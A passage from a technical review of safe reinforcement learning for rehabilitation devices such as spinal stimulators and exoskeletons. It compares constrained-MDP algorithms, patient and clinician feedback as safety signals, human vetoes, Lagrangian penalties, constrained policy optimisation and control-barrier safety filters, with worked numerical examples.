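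The calculation requires knowing which state each action leads to. Turchetta and colleagues assumed that the learner knows this and has to find out only which states are safe. With a new wearer, nobody knows at what angle the fall becomes inevitable. Moldovan and Abbeel allowed for uncertainty about where actions lead and required that the learner be able to return with at least a chosen probability. That probability has to cover the whole course of learning. If pulling back from full swing works 95% of the time and otherwise ends in the overswing, a single visit satisfies a 90% rule, but the chance of getting through twenty visits without a fall is only 36%.

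The requirement to return to the starting state works better for falls than for wear on the body. A muscle that has contracted forty times is no longer in its starting state, so enforcing the requirement strictly would forbid training altogether. Someone has to decide which changes to allow when judging whether the body has returned.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A CMDP accounts for delayed harm by counting the total cost of a session. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a policy that pushes on from full swing has an expected cost of 1, although the push itself costs nothing. To calculate the expected cost, the learner needs both the costs and the transition probabilities, which it must estimate from averages. After n trials of an action in a given state, the uncertainty β in the average shrinks like 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many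 trials.

Learners usually handle this uncertainty optimistically, scoring each action by the best reward that the data still allow. This draws them to actions with few trials. OptCMDP, the main algorithm in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, is optimistic about costs as well. It subtracts the uncertainty from each estimated cost, which keeps the best safe policy among its candidates from the first session onwards. But an action then looks harmless until the learner has tried it. The paper proves that regret and positive violation both grow no faster than √K over K sessions, ignoring logarithms and factors for problem size. Four times as many sessions can therefore bring twice as much total violation. The average violation per session shrinks towards zero, but the patient may suffer most of the harm early, when the estimates are poor.

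Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, reversed the sign on the cost. Their algorithm OptPess-LP scores actions with

cost: ĉ(s, a) + (1 + HS)·β(s, a)

reward: r̂(s, a) + [1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/m]·β(s, a)

where ĉ and r̂ are the average readings, S is the number of states and H the number of steps in a session. The margin m is the budget d minus the expected cost of a policy that the user already knows to be safe. In each session the algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost fits the budget.

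OptPess-LP needs the known safe policy to begin learning. With little data, the penalties are so large that every policy's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget, including the safe policy's, so the algorithm has no policy to choose from. It therefore runs the safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost drops below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. Small departures from the safe policy then also fit within the budget, and the learner can begin to explore. The proofs require the safe policy's true cost to be strictly below the budget because a policy exactly on the budget leaves no room for uncertainty.

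Pessimistic cost estimates also discourage exploration, so the reward bonus has to compensate. With two states, two steps and a margin of 0.5, the bonus is 85β and the penalty only 5β. The proof needs the bonus to be this much larger because the best policy may for a long time appear to exceed the cost budget. A blend of that policy and the safe one still fits the budget, and the large bonus raises the blend's estimated reward to at least the best policy's true reward.

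With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP keeps the expected cost of every session within the budget and has a regret bound that grows like √K/m. Here K is the number of sessions and m is the margin, so halving the margin doubles the bound.

Liu and colleagues also cover the case where no safe policy is available, although the user must still know how much of the safety budget a safe policy would use. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks over time, and its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. But this total is a signed sum. The tightened budget makes later sessions safer than they need to be, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra safety offsets the early violations in the sum.

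In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stayed with the safe policy for very long stretches. Their algorithm, also called DOPE, keeps the pessimistic costs but adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. It too keeps every session's expected cost within the budget, and its regret bound is smaller by a factor of √S. In simulations of a three-state toy problem and of media streaming, averaged over 20 runs, OptCMDP broke the budget heavily, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never did. DOPE left the safe policy much sooner than OptPess-LP. It also performed only slightly worse when it started from a more cautious safe policy, which is encouraging for a clinic, where the first settings will be cautious.

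### Keeping good sessions from offsetting bad ones

Without a known safe policy, the constant bound of OptPess-PrimalDual depended on letting sessions offset each other. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* gets a nearly constant bound on the positive sum instead, with an algorithm called FlexDOME. FlexDOME also tightens the budget, but its tightening must exceed the learner's error in each session, not just in total, so it must shrink no faster than the errors do. It also dampens its updates, because the swings of the usual penalty-based methods would exceed the tightened budget as well. Its regret is higher, of order K^(5/6), which over 10,000 sessions is about 2,150 before constants, compared with 100 for √K. The user must supply the margin that some safe policy would have, but not the policy itself.

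Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds the positive sum when the costs follow a fixed distribution, but only the signed sum when they may change arbitrarily from session to session. Patients' tolerance drifts, so the weaker bound may be the one that applies to them. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), the learner also estimates the threshold, and one version of the method deliberately makes the estimate too strict rather than too lenient. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) adds up the excess at every step, so a gentle burst of current cannot offset a painful one within the same session. It assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. It still allows violations while the learner explores, and the goal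 is for the total excess to grow more slowly than the number of sessions.

Zuo and Stradi start from a safe policy that may have only a small margin, as it would for a patient with a narrow range between benefit and pain. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a safer policy. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest margin any policy could have, and a pessimistic estimate of its current candidate's margin. Once the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, the algorithm adopts the candidate as its new safe policy and then starts improving the reward.

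The regret of MA-OPS grows like √K/ρ + 1/(mρ), and Zuo and Stradi prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm that keeps every session within the budget can do better. The proof uses two versions of a problem with three actions and one decision per session. The versions differ only in which of two promising actions is safer. A policy that is safe in both versions can give these two actions a combined probability of only about m/ρ, so it learns about them slowly even without long sequences of decisions. With m = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the unavoidable term 1/(mρ) is on the order of 1,000 sessions.

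The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. "None" means that, with high probability, the expected cost of every session stays within the budget.

| Algorithm | Source | Known safe policy | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* | Not needed | √K | Positive sum, √K |
| Penalty-based versions | *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* | Not needed | √K | Signed sum, √K |
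| OptPess-LP | Liu and colleagues | Needed | √K/m | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Liu and colleagues | Only its cost | √K/m | Signed sum, constant |
| DOPE | Bura and colleagues | Needed | √K/m | None |
| FlexDOME | *Near-Constant Strong Violation* | Only its margin | K^(5/6) | Positive sum, nearly constant |
| MA-OPS | Zuo and Stradi | Needed | √K/ρ + 1/(mρ) | None |

### What no learner can guarantee

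Every algorithm in the table that achieves zero violations needs a known safe policy, because a learner that starts with no knowledge of what is safe cannot avoid violations.

1. The learner must act, and it knows of no action that is safe.
2. The result of one action carries no information about any other action.
3. As far as the learner can tell, any given action may be unsafe.
4. Therefore any action it tries first may be a violation, and so may every new action it tries after that.

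If nine of ten settings are unsafe and the learner tries them in random order, it will try 4.5 unsafe ones on average before it finds the safe one. If five are unsafe, the average is 0.83. To find the best safe setting, and not just any safe one, the learner has to try all ten, so it commits every possible violation at least once.

The argument does not apply to a stimulator at the start, because a stimulator can always deliver no current. An exoskeleton in mid-stride has no equivalent safe action. But zero current is a poor starting point even for a stimulator, because it is safe for everybody and so gives no information about the level at which this person begins to feel pain.

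The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the learner can infer nothing about one action from trying another. SafeOpt and M-SafeOpt both depend on such inferences. As a pulse gets stronger, most people feel it before it hurts, and experience with earlier patients can also show how the effects of different actions are related. But these relationships protect a patient only if they hold for that patient.

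The argument applies to limits that must hold at every step. Theorems for CMDPs show that OptPess-LP and DOPE can explore with no violations while assuming no link between different states or actions, but this is possible because they limit only the expected cost. A single session can therefore do far more harm than the budget allows without counting as a violation, as with the mixing rule of Zuo and Stradi.

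### A finite number of mistakes

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) show in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* that a learner will make mistakes, but the average number of times it tries unsafe actions is finite if it only has to discard them and may discard some safe ones too. A learner that must find the best action has to keep retrying inferior ones, and the number of these trials grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

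In this model, each action has a fixed chance of a safe result. The simplest rule drops an action after its first bad result, so it keeps every action that is always safe, and any other action does harm at most once. An action with a 5% chance of a bad result is dropped after 20 trials on average.

In practice no stimulator setting is flawless, so a second rule tolerates occasional bad results. The user might call a setting unsafe if at most 90% of its results are safe, and ask to keep at least nine in ten of the settings that reach 95%. The rule then keeps a running score for each setting:

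bad result: add ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693

good result: subtract ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054

discard the setting once the score reaches ln(1/0.1) = 2.303

The theorem limits the average number of trials of an unsafe setting to 1 + ln(1/α)/D. Here α = 0.1 is the share of good settings that the user is willing to lose, and D measures how easy it is to tell 90% from 95%. In this example D is 0.0207, so the limit is about 112 trials. A setting that works exactly 90% of the time could therefore hurt the person about eleven times on average before the rule discards it. The rule discards clearly bad settings sooner, and one that hurts the person on every second trial lasts at most about eight trials on average.

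In simulations with 1,000 actions and the same values, the number of unsafe trials levelled off as the theory predicts. Most unsafe actions were eliminated well before the theorem's limit, but some lasted longer because the limit applies only to the average.

The limit on unsafe trials is finite but can be large. With ten unsafe settings near the 90% line, it allows over 1,100 unsafe trials and about 110 painful ones. The rule can also keep a painful setting in use longer than a therapist would, because three painful results in three trials bring the score to only 2.08. The model also assumes that a bad result does not change the person. The rule may suit mild discomfort, for which a clinician might accept a few bad trials in exchange for a reliable list of settings, but it is unsuitable when the risk is seizures, burns or falls.

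### Working from inside the safe set

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, still require every action to meet the constraint with high probability, and study how much a learner must know to do this with low regret. In each round, the learner sees the circumstances, chooses an action, and gets a noisy reading of how close the action came to the limit.

The method keeps a list of all the constraint functions that fit the readings so far. From this list it builds an optimistic set of all actions that are safe under at least one function, and a pessimistic set of all actions that are safe under every function. An ordinary learning algorithm that does not account for safety recommends an action from the optimistic set. A conversion step then replaces it with one from the pessimistic set.

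For constraints that are linear in the action, the conversion scales the action down. Suppose discomfort rises in proportion to current, the limit is a rating of 6, and the slope lies between 0.3 and 0.6 points per mA. Currents up to 10 mA are safe under every possible slope (the pessimistic set), and currents up to 20 mA are safe under at least one (the optimistic set). If the learning algorithm recommends 18 mA, the person gets 10 mA. If readings at 10 mA then narrow the range of slopes to between 0.35 and 0.5, the pessimistic set grows to 12 mA and the optimistic set shrinks to about 17 mA. The gap between the two sets narrows, and Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret grows like √T over T rounds. The best earlier result for this setting was T^(2/3), from a method that explored first and optimised afterwards.

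Their negative result concerns learners that get stuck. A learner is stuck when it has measured the constraint perfectly at every action it may take and still cannot certify any new action as safe. If the best of its permitted actions is worse than the best safe action by an amount c, it loses at least c in every round. This can happen even when the constraint is linear and easy to estimate. In one of their examples, the seed contains only the zero action, whose reading is the same under every possible constraint, so the learner learns nothing about the constraint. The seed must therefore be informative as well as safe. For a stimulator, this means starting from a current that the person can feel.

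Sridharan and Yoo also show that if the requirement is relaxed so that only the signed sum of violations has to stay small, the learner can choose its actions directly from the optimistic set and no longer risks getting stuck. The person would then have received 18 mA in the first round.

Two assumptions prevent the theorem from applying to patients. It assumes that after each round the learner can work out how well every other action would have done, but a therapist sees only the effect of the current actually delivered. It also assumes a model without states, so the method, like SafeOpt, cannot account for fatigue or falls. Sridharan and Yoo leave relaxing both assumptions to future work.

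### From a bound to a number of trials

A small stimulation problem shows how far the CMDP theorems are from clinical use. The muscle is either fresh or tired, the current is either low or high, and each trial has two bursts. Each burst causes between 0 and 1 unit of discomfort. The limit is 1 unit per trial and the known safe policy causes 0.5, so the margin is 0.5.

OptPess-LP runs only the safe policy until its pessimistic cost falls below 0.75. The penalty for each burst is 5√(Z/n) after n trials, where Z = ln(256K/0.05) for K planned trials and 95% confidence. In a favourable case where the muscle passes through the same states in every trial and the average readings are exactly right, the pessimistic cost is 0.5 + 10√(Z/n). It drops below 0.75 when n exceeds 1,600 × Z, which takes about 30,000 trials even if no more are planned.

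The patient in the StageOpt study had 564 trials in ten weeks. At that pace, 30,000 trials would take more than ten years, all using the staff's existing policy. If the plan stopped at 564 trials, the algorithm's final estimate of its safe policy's cost would be 2.1 units, although the maximum possible cost of a trial is 2.

Part of this wait comes from loose mathematical bounds. DOPE's penalties are much smaller when the muscle behaves predictably. Under the same favourable assumptions and at the same confidence, the safe policy fits within its budget after about 2,200 trials, or nine months. That is still four times as many trials as the patient had, and exploration would only begin then.

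Both calculations also assume that the safe policy's cost is known. If the staff had to measure it first, that step alone could take up to about 1,500 trials in this example, based on the bound in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

StageOpt could move away from its starting settings within 564 trials because its Gaussian process applies each reading to neighbouring settings too. OptPess-LP and DOPE learn about each combination of state, action and step separately, and a real leg has far more than two states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes states with a limited number of features, so that readings from one state also inform estimates for others. It still keeps every session within the budget, and the number of times it falls back on the safe policy grows only logarithmically. This guarantee requires the features to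 capture whatever makes a state dangerous for the wearer.

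## Reports from the person as the measure of safety

The safety proofs for StageOpt and OptPess-LP assume that every trial returns a measurement of harm whose errors average to zero. For pain, dizziness or fear of falling, the measurement is the person's own report or the judgment of a clinician watching them. It may be a number, a word, a preference between two trials, a verdict on a whole session or a refusal, and what a program can infer about the safety limit depends on which form it receives.

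A severity rating needs the least conversion, because subtracting it from the therapist's cap gives the safety margin that SafeOpt works with. In *High-dimensional Optimistic Safe Optimization with Projection to Distance-preserving, Quasi-physical Spaces*, Yi, Wei and colleagues (2022) used a patient's pain scores as the safety value during spinal stimulation, and trials of brain stimulation have used a side-effect scale. The subtraction treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, and a 4 today as equal to a 4 next week, but people's ratings are less consistent than that.

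### Words and comparisons instead of numbers

In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) asked exoskeleton users to rate each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. They did not use numerical scores, which they considered less reliable than categories and comparisons. "Very bad" meant that the user felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. The program had to learn which gaits were very bad and avoid them.

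In the model, each gait a has a hidden utility f(a), and three cut-offs, b₁ < b₂ < b₃, divide the utilities into the four categories. The user's answers are noisy, so the probability of label j is

P(label j) = g((bⱼ − f(a))/c) − g((bⱼ₋₁ − f(a))/c), with g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where c sets the amount of noise, b₀ is minus infinity and b₄ is infinity. If c is 0.2, a gait 0.2 above the lowest cut-off still gets the label "very bad" 27% of the time, and a gait 0.2 below it gets that label only 73% of the time. The labels are least dependable close to the boundary.

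After each trial, the user could also say whether they preferred the current gait or the previous one. The probability of preferring a to a′ is g((f(a) − f(a′))/c), which depends only on the difference in utility. Adding the same amount to every utility does not change this probability, so comparisons alone cannot locate the boundary. For example, someone who has tried only painful gaits will still prefer one of them. Li, Tucker and colleagues therefore used the labels to find the boundary and the comparisons to learn finer differences in utility within each category.

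The program may try a gait if f̂(a) + λσ(a) > b₁, where f̂ is the predicted utility and σ its standard deviation. A positive λ counts uncertainty in a gait's favor, which SafeOpt does not do. The exoskeleton experiment used λ = 0.45, so the program could try a gait predicted to lie 0.1 below the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.5, because −0.1 + 0.225 is above zero. With λ = −0.45, it could not. Li, Tucker and colleagues justify the lenient rule by saying that users can tolerate an occasional bad gait. In their simulations, though, λ = −0.45 led to fewer bad gaits and predicted the acceptable ones about as well as a version with no avoidance rule, so more caution might have had little downside.

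Three non-disabled people walked in Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that Wandercraft designed for people with complete paralysis of the legs. The program varied step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched, which made 1,750 possible gaits. Each participant tried 40 gaits. The first 30 trained the model and the last 10 tested its predictions, and the participants did not know when the test began. Most predictions fell within one category of the participant's label. All three participants strongly disliked gaits at the low end of pelvis roll and pitch but disagreed about step length and duration.

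"Within one category" is a loose standard for safety. If the program predicts that a gait will be bad and the user finds it very bad, the prediction is off by only one category, yet this is the error the method is meant to prevent. To spare the participants, the test also left out every gait that the program predicted would be very bad, so it could not show how many harmless gaits the program had wrongly ruled out. Li, Tucker and colleagues report high noise in the labels and say that firm conclusions require trials with paralysed users. The labels also record only whether the user felt unsafe, and a gait can come close to a fall without alarming the user.

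### What a ranking leaves out

Comparisons also reveal little about how bad a rare injury is. The usual model of comparisons, Bradley–Terry, applies the same formula g to the difference between two estimated costs. Suppose one session injures the person and the others cause slight discomfort. Once the estimated cost of the injury is 5 units above the rest, the model already gives a 99.3% probability that the person will prefer one of the other sessions. Raising the gap to 50 hardly improves the fit, so the estimated gap can stay near 5 even if the true gap is 50. A CMDP limits the average cost, and counting the injury as 5 instead of 50 makes that average far too low.

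Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, reduce this error by also asking for a safe-or-unsafe label on each trial. They train the model to place unsafe trials above the limit by a margin. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, policies trained with the standard model had a true cost of 27.0, and those trained with theirs had a true cost of 18.5. Too large a margin made the learner overcautious, so the program adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trials matches the labelled share. The method assumes that people's answers contain no errors.

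A comparison can also reflect more than one motive, since a patient may prefer the second trial because it hurt less or because it was faster. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for needing separate information about the task and about safety, and aims to learn from preferences that mix several unknown aims. In a clinic, it is easier to ask the patient about pain and speed separately.

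### One verdict for a whole trial

A therapist may be able to say only whether a walk across the room was acceptable, so the program has to work out what went wrong and when. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a neural network to give each time step t a factor pₜ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the whole trial was acceptable. A step gets a low factor if it occurs mostly in rejected trials and a factor near 1 if it occurs in both accepted and rejected trials.

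Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so −ln pₜ can serve as the cost of a step in an ordinary CMDP:

E[ Σₜ −ln pₜ ] ≤ −ln d

Here d is the share of trials that should be acceptable. If d is 0.9, the budget is 0.105. A trial with factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98 has a total cost of 0.72, with 0.69 of it from the second step. The therapist never has to state a cost or a threshold. The method assumes that nothing later in a trial can undo a violation, which suits a fall better than brief dizziness.

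In a small test, a person watched a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trials per run, Low and colleagues' method completed only 20 of 30 test trials without a fall, though two other methods did worse, with 15 and 10.

Wrong labels can push a policy over its cost limit. With 1,000 labelled trials and a limit of 25, the policy for a simulated hopping robot had an average cost of 18.0 when every label was correct and 33.9 when 5% were wrong. Three other robots stayed under the limit at that error rate. Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, but the hopping robot is an exception, and someone fitting a new device would not know beforehand whether it would be another.

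### Fitting the numbers in a written rule

The network in TraCeS is hard for a clinician to inspect. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) also uses safe and unsafe labels, but to produce a readable rule. The rule is in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. The user supplies a template, such as "the speed is never above u", and the program finds the value of u.

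1. Start with ten trials labelled safe and ten labelled unsafe.
2. Use Bayesian optimisation to choose the numbers that minimise ½ × (share of safe trials that break the rule + share of unsafe trials that satisfy it).
3. Train a policy by reinforcement learning, with a cost of 1 for every step that breaks the rule and a budget of zero.
4. Run the policy 50 times and have an expert label the trials. Stop if enough of them are safe. Otherwise add the labels to the data and return to step 2.

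"Enough" meant 90% in two of the simulated tasks and 75% in the hardest. On a running robot with a true speed limit of 3.21, the program inferred a limit of 3.35. This limit was 4% too high but still classified every labelled trial correctly, because no labelled trial had a top speed between the two values. The same could happen with a hip angle. If every trial up to 31 degrees is safe and every trial from 38 degrees is unsafe, any limit in between fits all the data, and a learner that earns reward for longer steps will go up to whichever limit the program picks.

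The hardest task, steering around eight obstacles, had 16 unknown numbers and took 17 rounds on average, or 850 new labels. At the end of training the cost per episode was 24.3, compared with 4.9 for a learner that knew the true rule. A computer supplied all the labels by applying the true rule, so the experiments did not test the method with an expert who makes mistakes. The template must also use the right quantity, since no value of u can make a speed rule prevent a pressure sore. An earlier version, in *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023), had convergence theorems and error bounds and ran in simple grid worlds. According to the 2024 paper, its method does not guarantee a safe policy.

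### Refusing a setting before it reaches the person

All these methods find out that a trial was bad by running it, but a person can also veto an action before it is carried out. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a program learn Atari video games and replace any catastrophic action before it took effect. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. It blocked every catastrophe in two games where catastrophes were easy to recognise. In a third, it cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but not to zero. Programs that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them.

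This works only if events are slow enough for the person to react and if a last-moment change of action can still prevent the harm. It also takes a lot of attention. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), each judgement took only about a tenth of a second because the only danger was touching an obstacle, yet the supervision still lasted three to five hours. Gu and colleagues consider the human labour prohibitive for complex real-world tasks. A therapist cannot approve every motor command an exoskeleton issues during a stride.

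Spinal stimulation is slow enough for people to judge each configuration. Yi and colleagues worked with a patient who had an electrode array implanted over the spinal cord and could not voluntarily move their legs without stimulation. The electrodes had more than 10¹⁵ possible configurations. Experts cannot search that many, but they can often recognise a dangerous one. The program therefore proposed each configuration, and the clinicians could refuse it before any current flowed. If they accepted it, the patient received the stimulation and scored the pain.

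The program's own safety test was lenient. Like ROIAL, it accepted a configuration if the upper confidence bound on safety cleared the threshold. Yi and colleagues considered this reasonable because the unsafe patterns they had in mind caused only mild, short-lived side effects. On one measure, how selectively the stimulation activated a hip flexor, the program's best result was about 10% better than the human expert's. Yi and colleagues do not report the number of refused proposals, so it is impossible to tell how much of the safety came from the algorithm and how much from the clinicians.

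In the same group's later trial, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, the algorithm proposed 441 of the 504 patterns tested in a month. Three of its proposals were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no pain or damage. Applying a pattern typically took one to two minutes, which would leave a clinician time to look at it first.

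A refusal also means that nobody learns how the setting would have felt. If the program ignores the refusal, it may propose a nearly identical setting next. If it records the setting as unsafe, it treats the clinician's caution as if it were a measurement of the patient, and a nervous clinician can shrink the safe set unnecessarily.

### When the report is wrong or late

Suppose an exoskeleton cuff presses hard enough to damage the skin on the shin of someone who has no feeling there. The wearer reports no pain, so with pain capped at 4 out of 10, the program records a margin of 4 every time. With the prior and noise from the earlier stimulator example, ten such reports give a predicted margin of 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.16, whatever the true margin is. Further reports reduce the standard deviation without correcting the prediction. This case needs another sensor, such as a pressure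 pad under the cuff, and someone still has to find out how much pressure this person's skin can take, for instance by checking the skin after each session. A veto helps only if the clinician knows about the danger, and Gu and colleagues point out that current robot-learning methods assume people have this knowledge. Yi and colleagues do not describe how much their patient could feel, which makes the pain scores harder to interpret.

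A patient with normal sensation may still under-report pain to please the staff. If the patient takes 2 points off every rating, a cap of 4 allows pain of 6, and collecting more ratings in the same way will not reveal the error. Asking the patient to compare two trials avoids this particular bias, since taking 2 points off both leaves their order unchanged, but comparisons cannot be used to locate the limit. The mislabelling tests in TraCeS do not cover this bias because they flipped labels at random in both directions, whereas this patient only labels bad trials as good. Asking in a different way could help, such as by collecting ratings that the treating staff never see. A physical sign of distress would be an independent check, though someone would first have to calibrate it against honest reports.

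A score given straight after a trial can't include soreness that appears the next morning. In the later spinal trial, each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds, and the algorithm used the safety score to choose the next pattern. Asking again the next day can solve this problem in principle, provided that the program waits for the answer before continuing. One answer then covers a whole session, so the program has to work out which part caused the soreness, as TraCeS does. But the tests of TraCeS with a small labelling budget used 1,000 trials, which would take nearly three years at one session a day. Those trials also had labels at intermediate points. With 5,000 trials and only one label at the end of each, the running robot's average cost was 50.8 against a limit of 25. Pooling patients' answers would shorten the wait, but only for limits that the patients share. For one patient, a sensor that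 detects swelling on the same day would probably help more than another hundred answers.

A label given after a fall, a burn or a seizure is accurate, but it comes too late to protect the person who gave it. TraCeS and the method of Yifru and Baheri both learn from such labels, and both can run unsafe trials while learning. That is acceptable when the only harm is a gait the wearer dislikes. For falls, more data protects the wearer only if it comes from other people or from simulation. The wearer also needs a sensor that detects loss of balance early enough for a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions, to change the next movement. With a stimulator, a clinician can refuse a dangerous setting in advance, but only if the danger is apparent from the setting itself. The risk of a seizure is not, because the seizure threshold differs from patient to patient.

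## Computer experiments with simulated robots

A simulated robot can fall a hundred thousand times without damage, so researchers can use it to study safe deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network that computes an action from the current state. Algorithms like SafeOpt become impractical beyond about three parameters, whereas *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy with 750,000. At that size, the assumptions behind the safety proofs rarely hold exactly, so researchers run the algorithm and count how often it violates the safety limits.

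In nearly all of these experiments, the limit, such as a top speed or a minimum height, is known, but the learner has to find out which actions would break it.

### Penalties that rise after violations

Lagrangian methods turn a CMDP into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the budget. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

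J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

After each batch of episodes, the program measures the average cost Ĵ_c and changes the penalty weight λ, with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ĵ_c − d))

Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.05 and λ starts at 0. A first batch with an average cost of 65 raises λ to 2, and a second with an average cost of 45 raises it to 3. If the cost then drops to 15, λ falls to 2.5 and the policy becomes riskier again. These swings make the signed sum of violations misleading.

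With this rule, λ stays at 0 until the average cost exceeds the budget, so the learner discovers the constraint by breaking it. A refinement called PID-Lagrangian also uses how fast the cost is changing, so it can start to raise the penalty before the cost reaches the budget. Lagrangian methods are easy to add to almost any learning algorithm, and all the recent experiments below use at least one of them for comparison.

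### Limits on each policy update

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, in 2017 to keep the intermediate policies within the budget as well as the final one. At update k, CPO looks for the policy π with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

J_c(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

A_c(s, a) is the extra later cost of taking action a in state s instead of following the old policy πₖ. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later costs less weight. KL measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ. This second condition is necessary because the data come from the old policy and give poor estimates for a very different one. If the old policy costs 22 and the budget is 25, CPO can accept an update with a predicted increase of 2, but not one with a predicted increase of 4.

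*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) credits CPO with the first guarantee of this kind for general policy search, and adds that CPO's approximations sometimes lead to inappropriate updates. The guarantee is also loose, because it allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average change in later cost in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the cost could exceed a budget of 25 units by up to 140.

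### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before it reaches the motors. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components: a monitor that measures how close the system is to danger, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a rule for when to intervene.

Many filters use a control barrier function h(s), which is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. An action may go ahead if

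h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α)·h(sₜ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

so that no single step uses up more than a fraction α of the remaining margin. Suppose a hip joint must stay below 40 degrees, and the action a is the number of degrees the motor moves it in one step. Then h = 40 − θ, where θ is the present angle, and the inequality becomes

a ≤ α·(40 − θ)

With α = 0.2, a joint at 30 degrees may move by at most 2 degrees. If the policy outputs 5, the filter sends 2 instead. At 38 degrees it sends at most 0.4, so the joint slows down as it approaches the limit and never passes it.

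A real leg has momentum, which makes the function harder to write. A leg swinging at 100 degrees per second, with a motor that can slow it by 500 degrees per second each second, travels another 10 degrees before it stops. The function has to subtract this stopping distance:

h = 40 − θ − v²/(2b)

where v is the speed and b the strongest braking. At 32 degrees and 100 degrees per second, h is −2, so it is already too late to stop in time, although the angle is still 8 degrees below the limit. The value of b depends on the weight of the leg and on what the wearer's own muscles are doing.

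*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns the system's response from a million recorded steps before online learning begins. Its filter also includes a margin for prediction error. If a spasm can push the hip 1 degree further than predicted, the condition in the example becomes a ≤ 0.2·(40 − θ) − 1. At 30 degrees, the joint may now move at most 1 degree closer to the limit, and at 38 degrees the filter has to pull it back by at least 0.6 degrees.

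The formula printed in *CAPSULE* subtracts the margin from the predicted state. This makes the filter stricter for a lower limit, such as a minimum height, but looser for an upper limit, such as a maximum speed or hip angle, where the margin has to be added instead. The filter can also allow a violation, because when no action satisfies the inequality, the program picks one that violates it as little as possible.

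Filters can get in the way of learning. If the policy proposes 5 degrees on one occasion and 8 on another, and the filter sends 2 both times, the outcomes are the same and the learner cannot tell which proposal was better. AutoSafe, the algorithm of Cao and colleagues, therefore blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − w)·(policy's action) + w·(safe action)

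w = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

The remaining margin, m, falls from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge, and p sets how late the safe action takes over. With p = 3, the weight w is 0.18 when half the margin is left, 0.73 when a tenth is left, and 1 at the edge. The program learns p along with the policy. In one test by Cao and colleagues, a cart had to balance a pole up to 0.2 metres from the position favoured by the safe controller. With hard switching, learning stalled after about 20,000 steps because the filter kept intervening, while the blended version kept improving.

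*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) uses a barrier function B to limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state. B is at most η at the start, is at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by no more than c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most (η + cT)/ν. With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and c = 0.0001, the bound for 1,000 steps is 15%. If c is 0.001, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Long episodes therefore require a barrier with a very small c.

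The KBSE algorithm learns the barrier and the policy together, and uses the barrier to correct dangerous actions. But it corrects an action only once the robot is in an unsafe state, so it can shorten a violation but cannot prevent one from starting.

### Learned models used pessimistically

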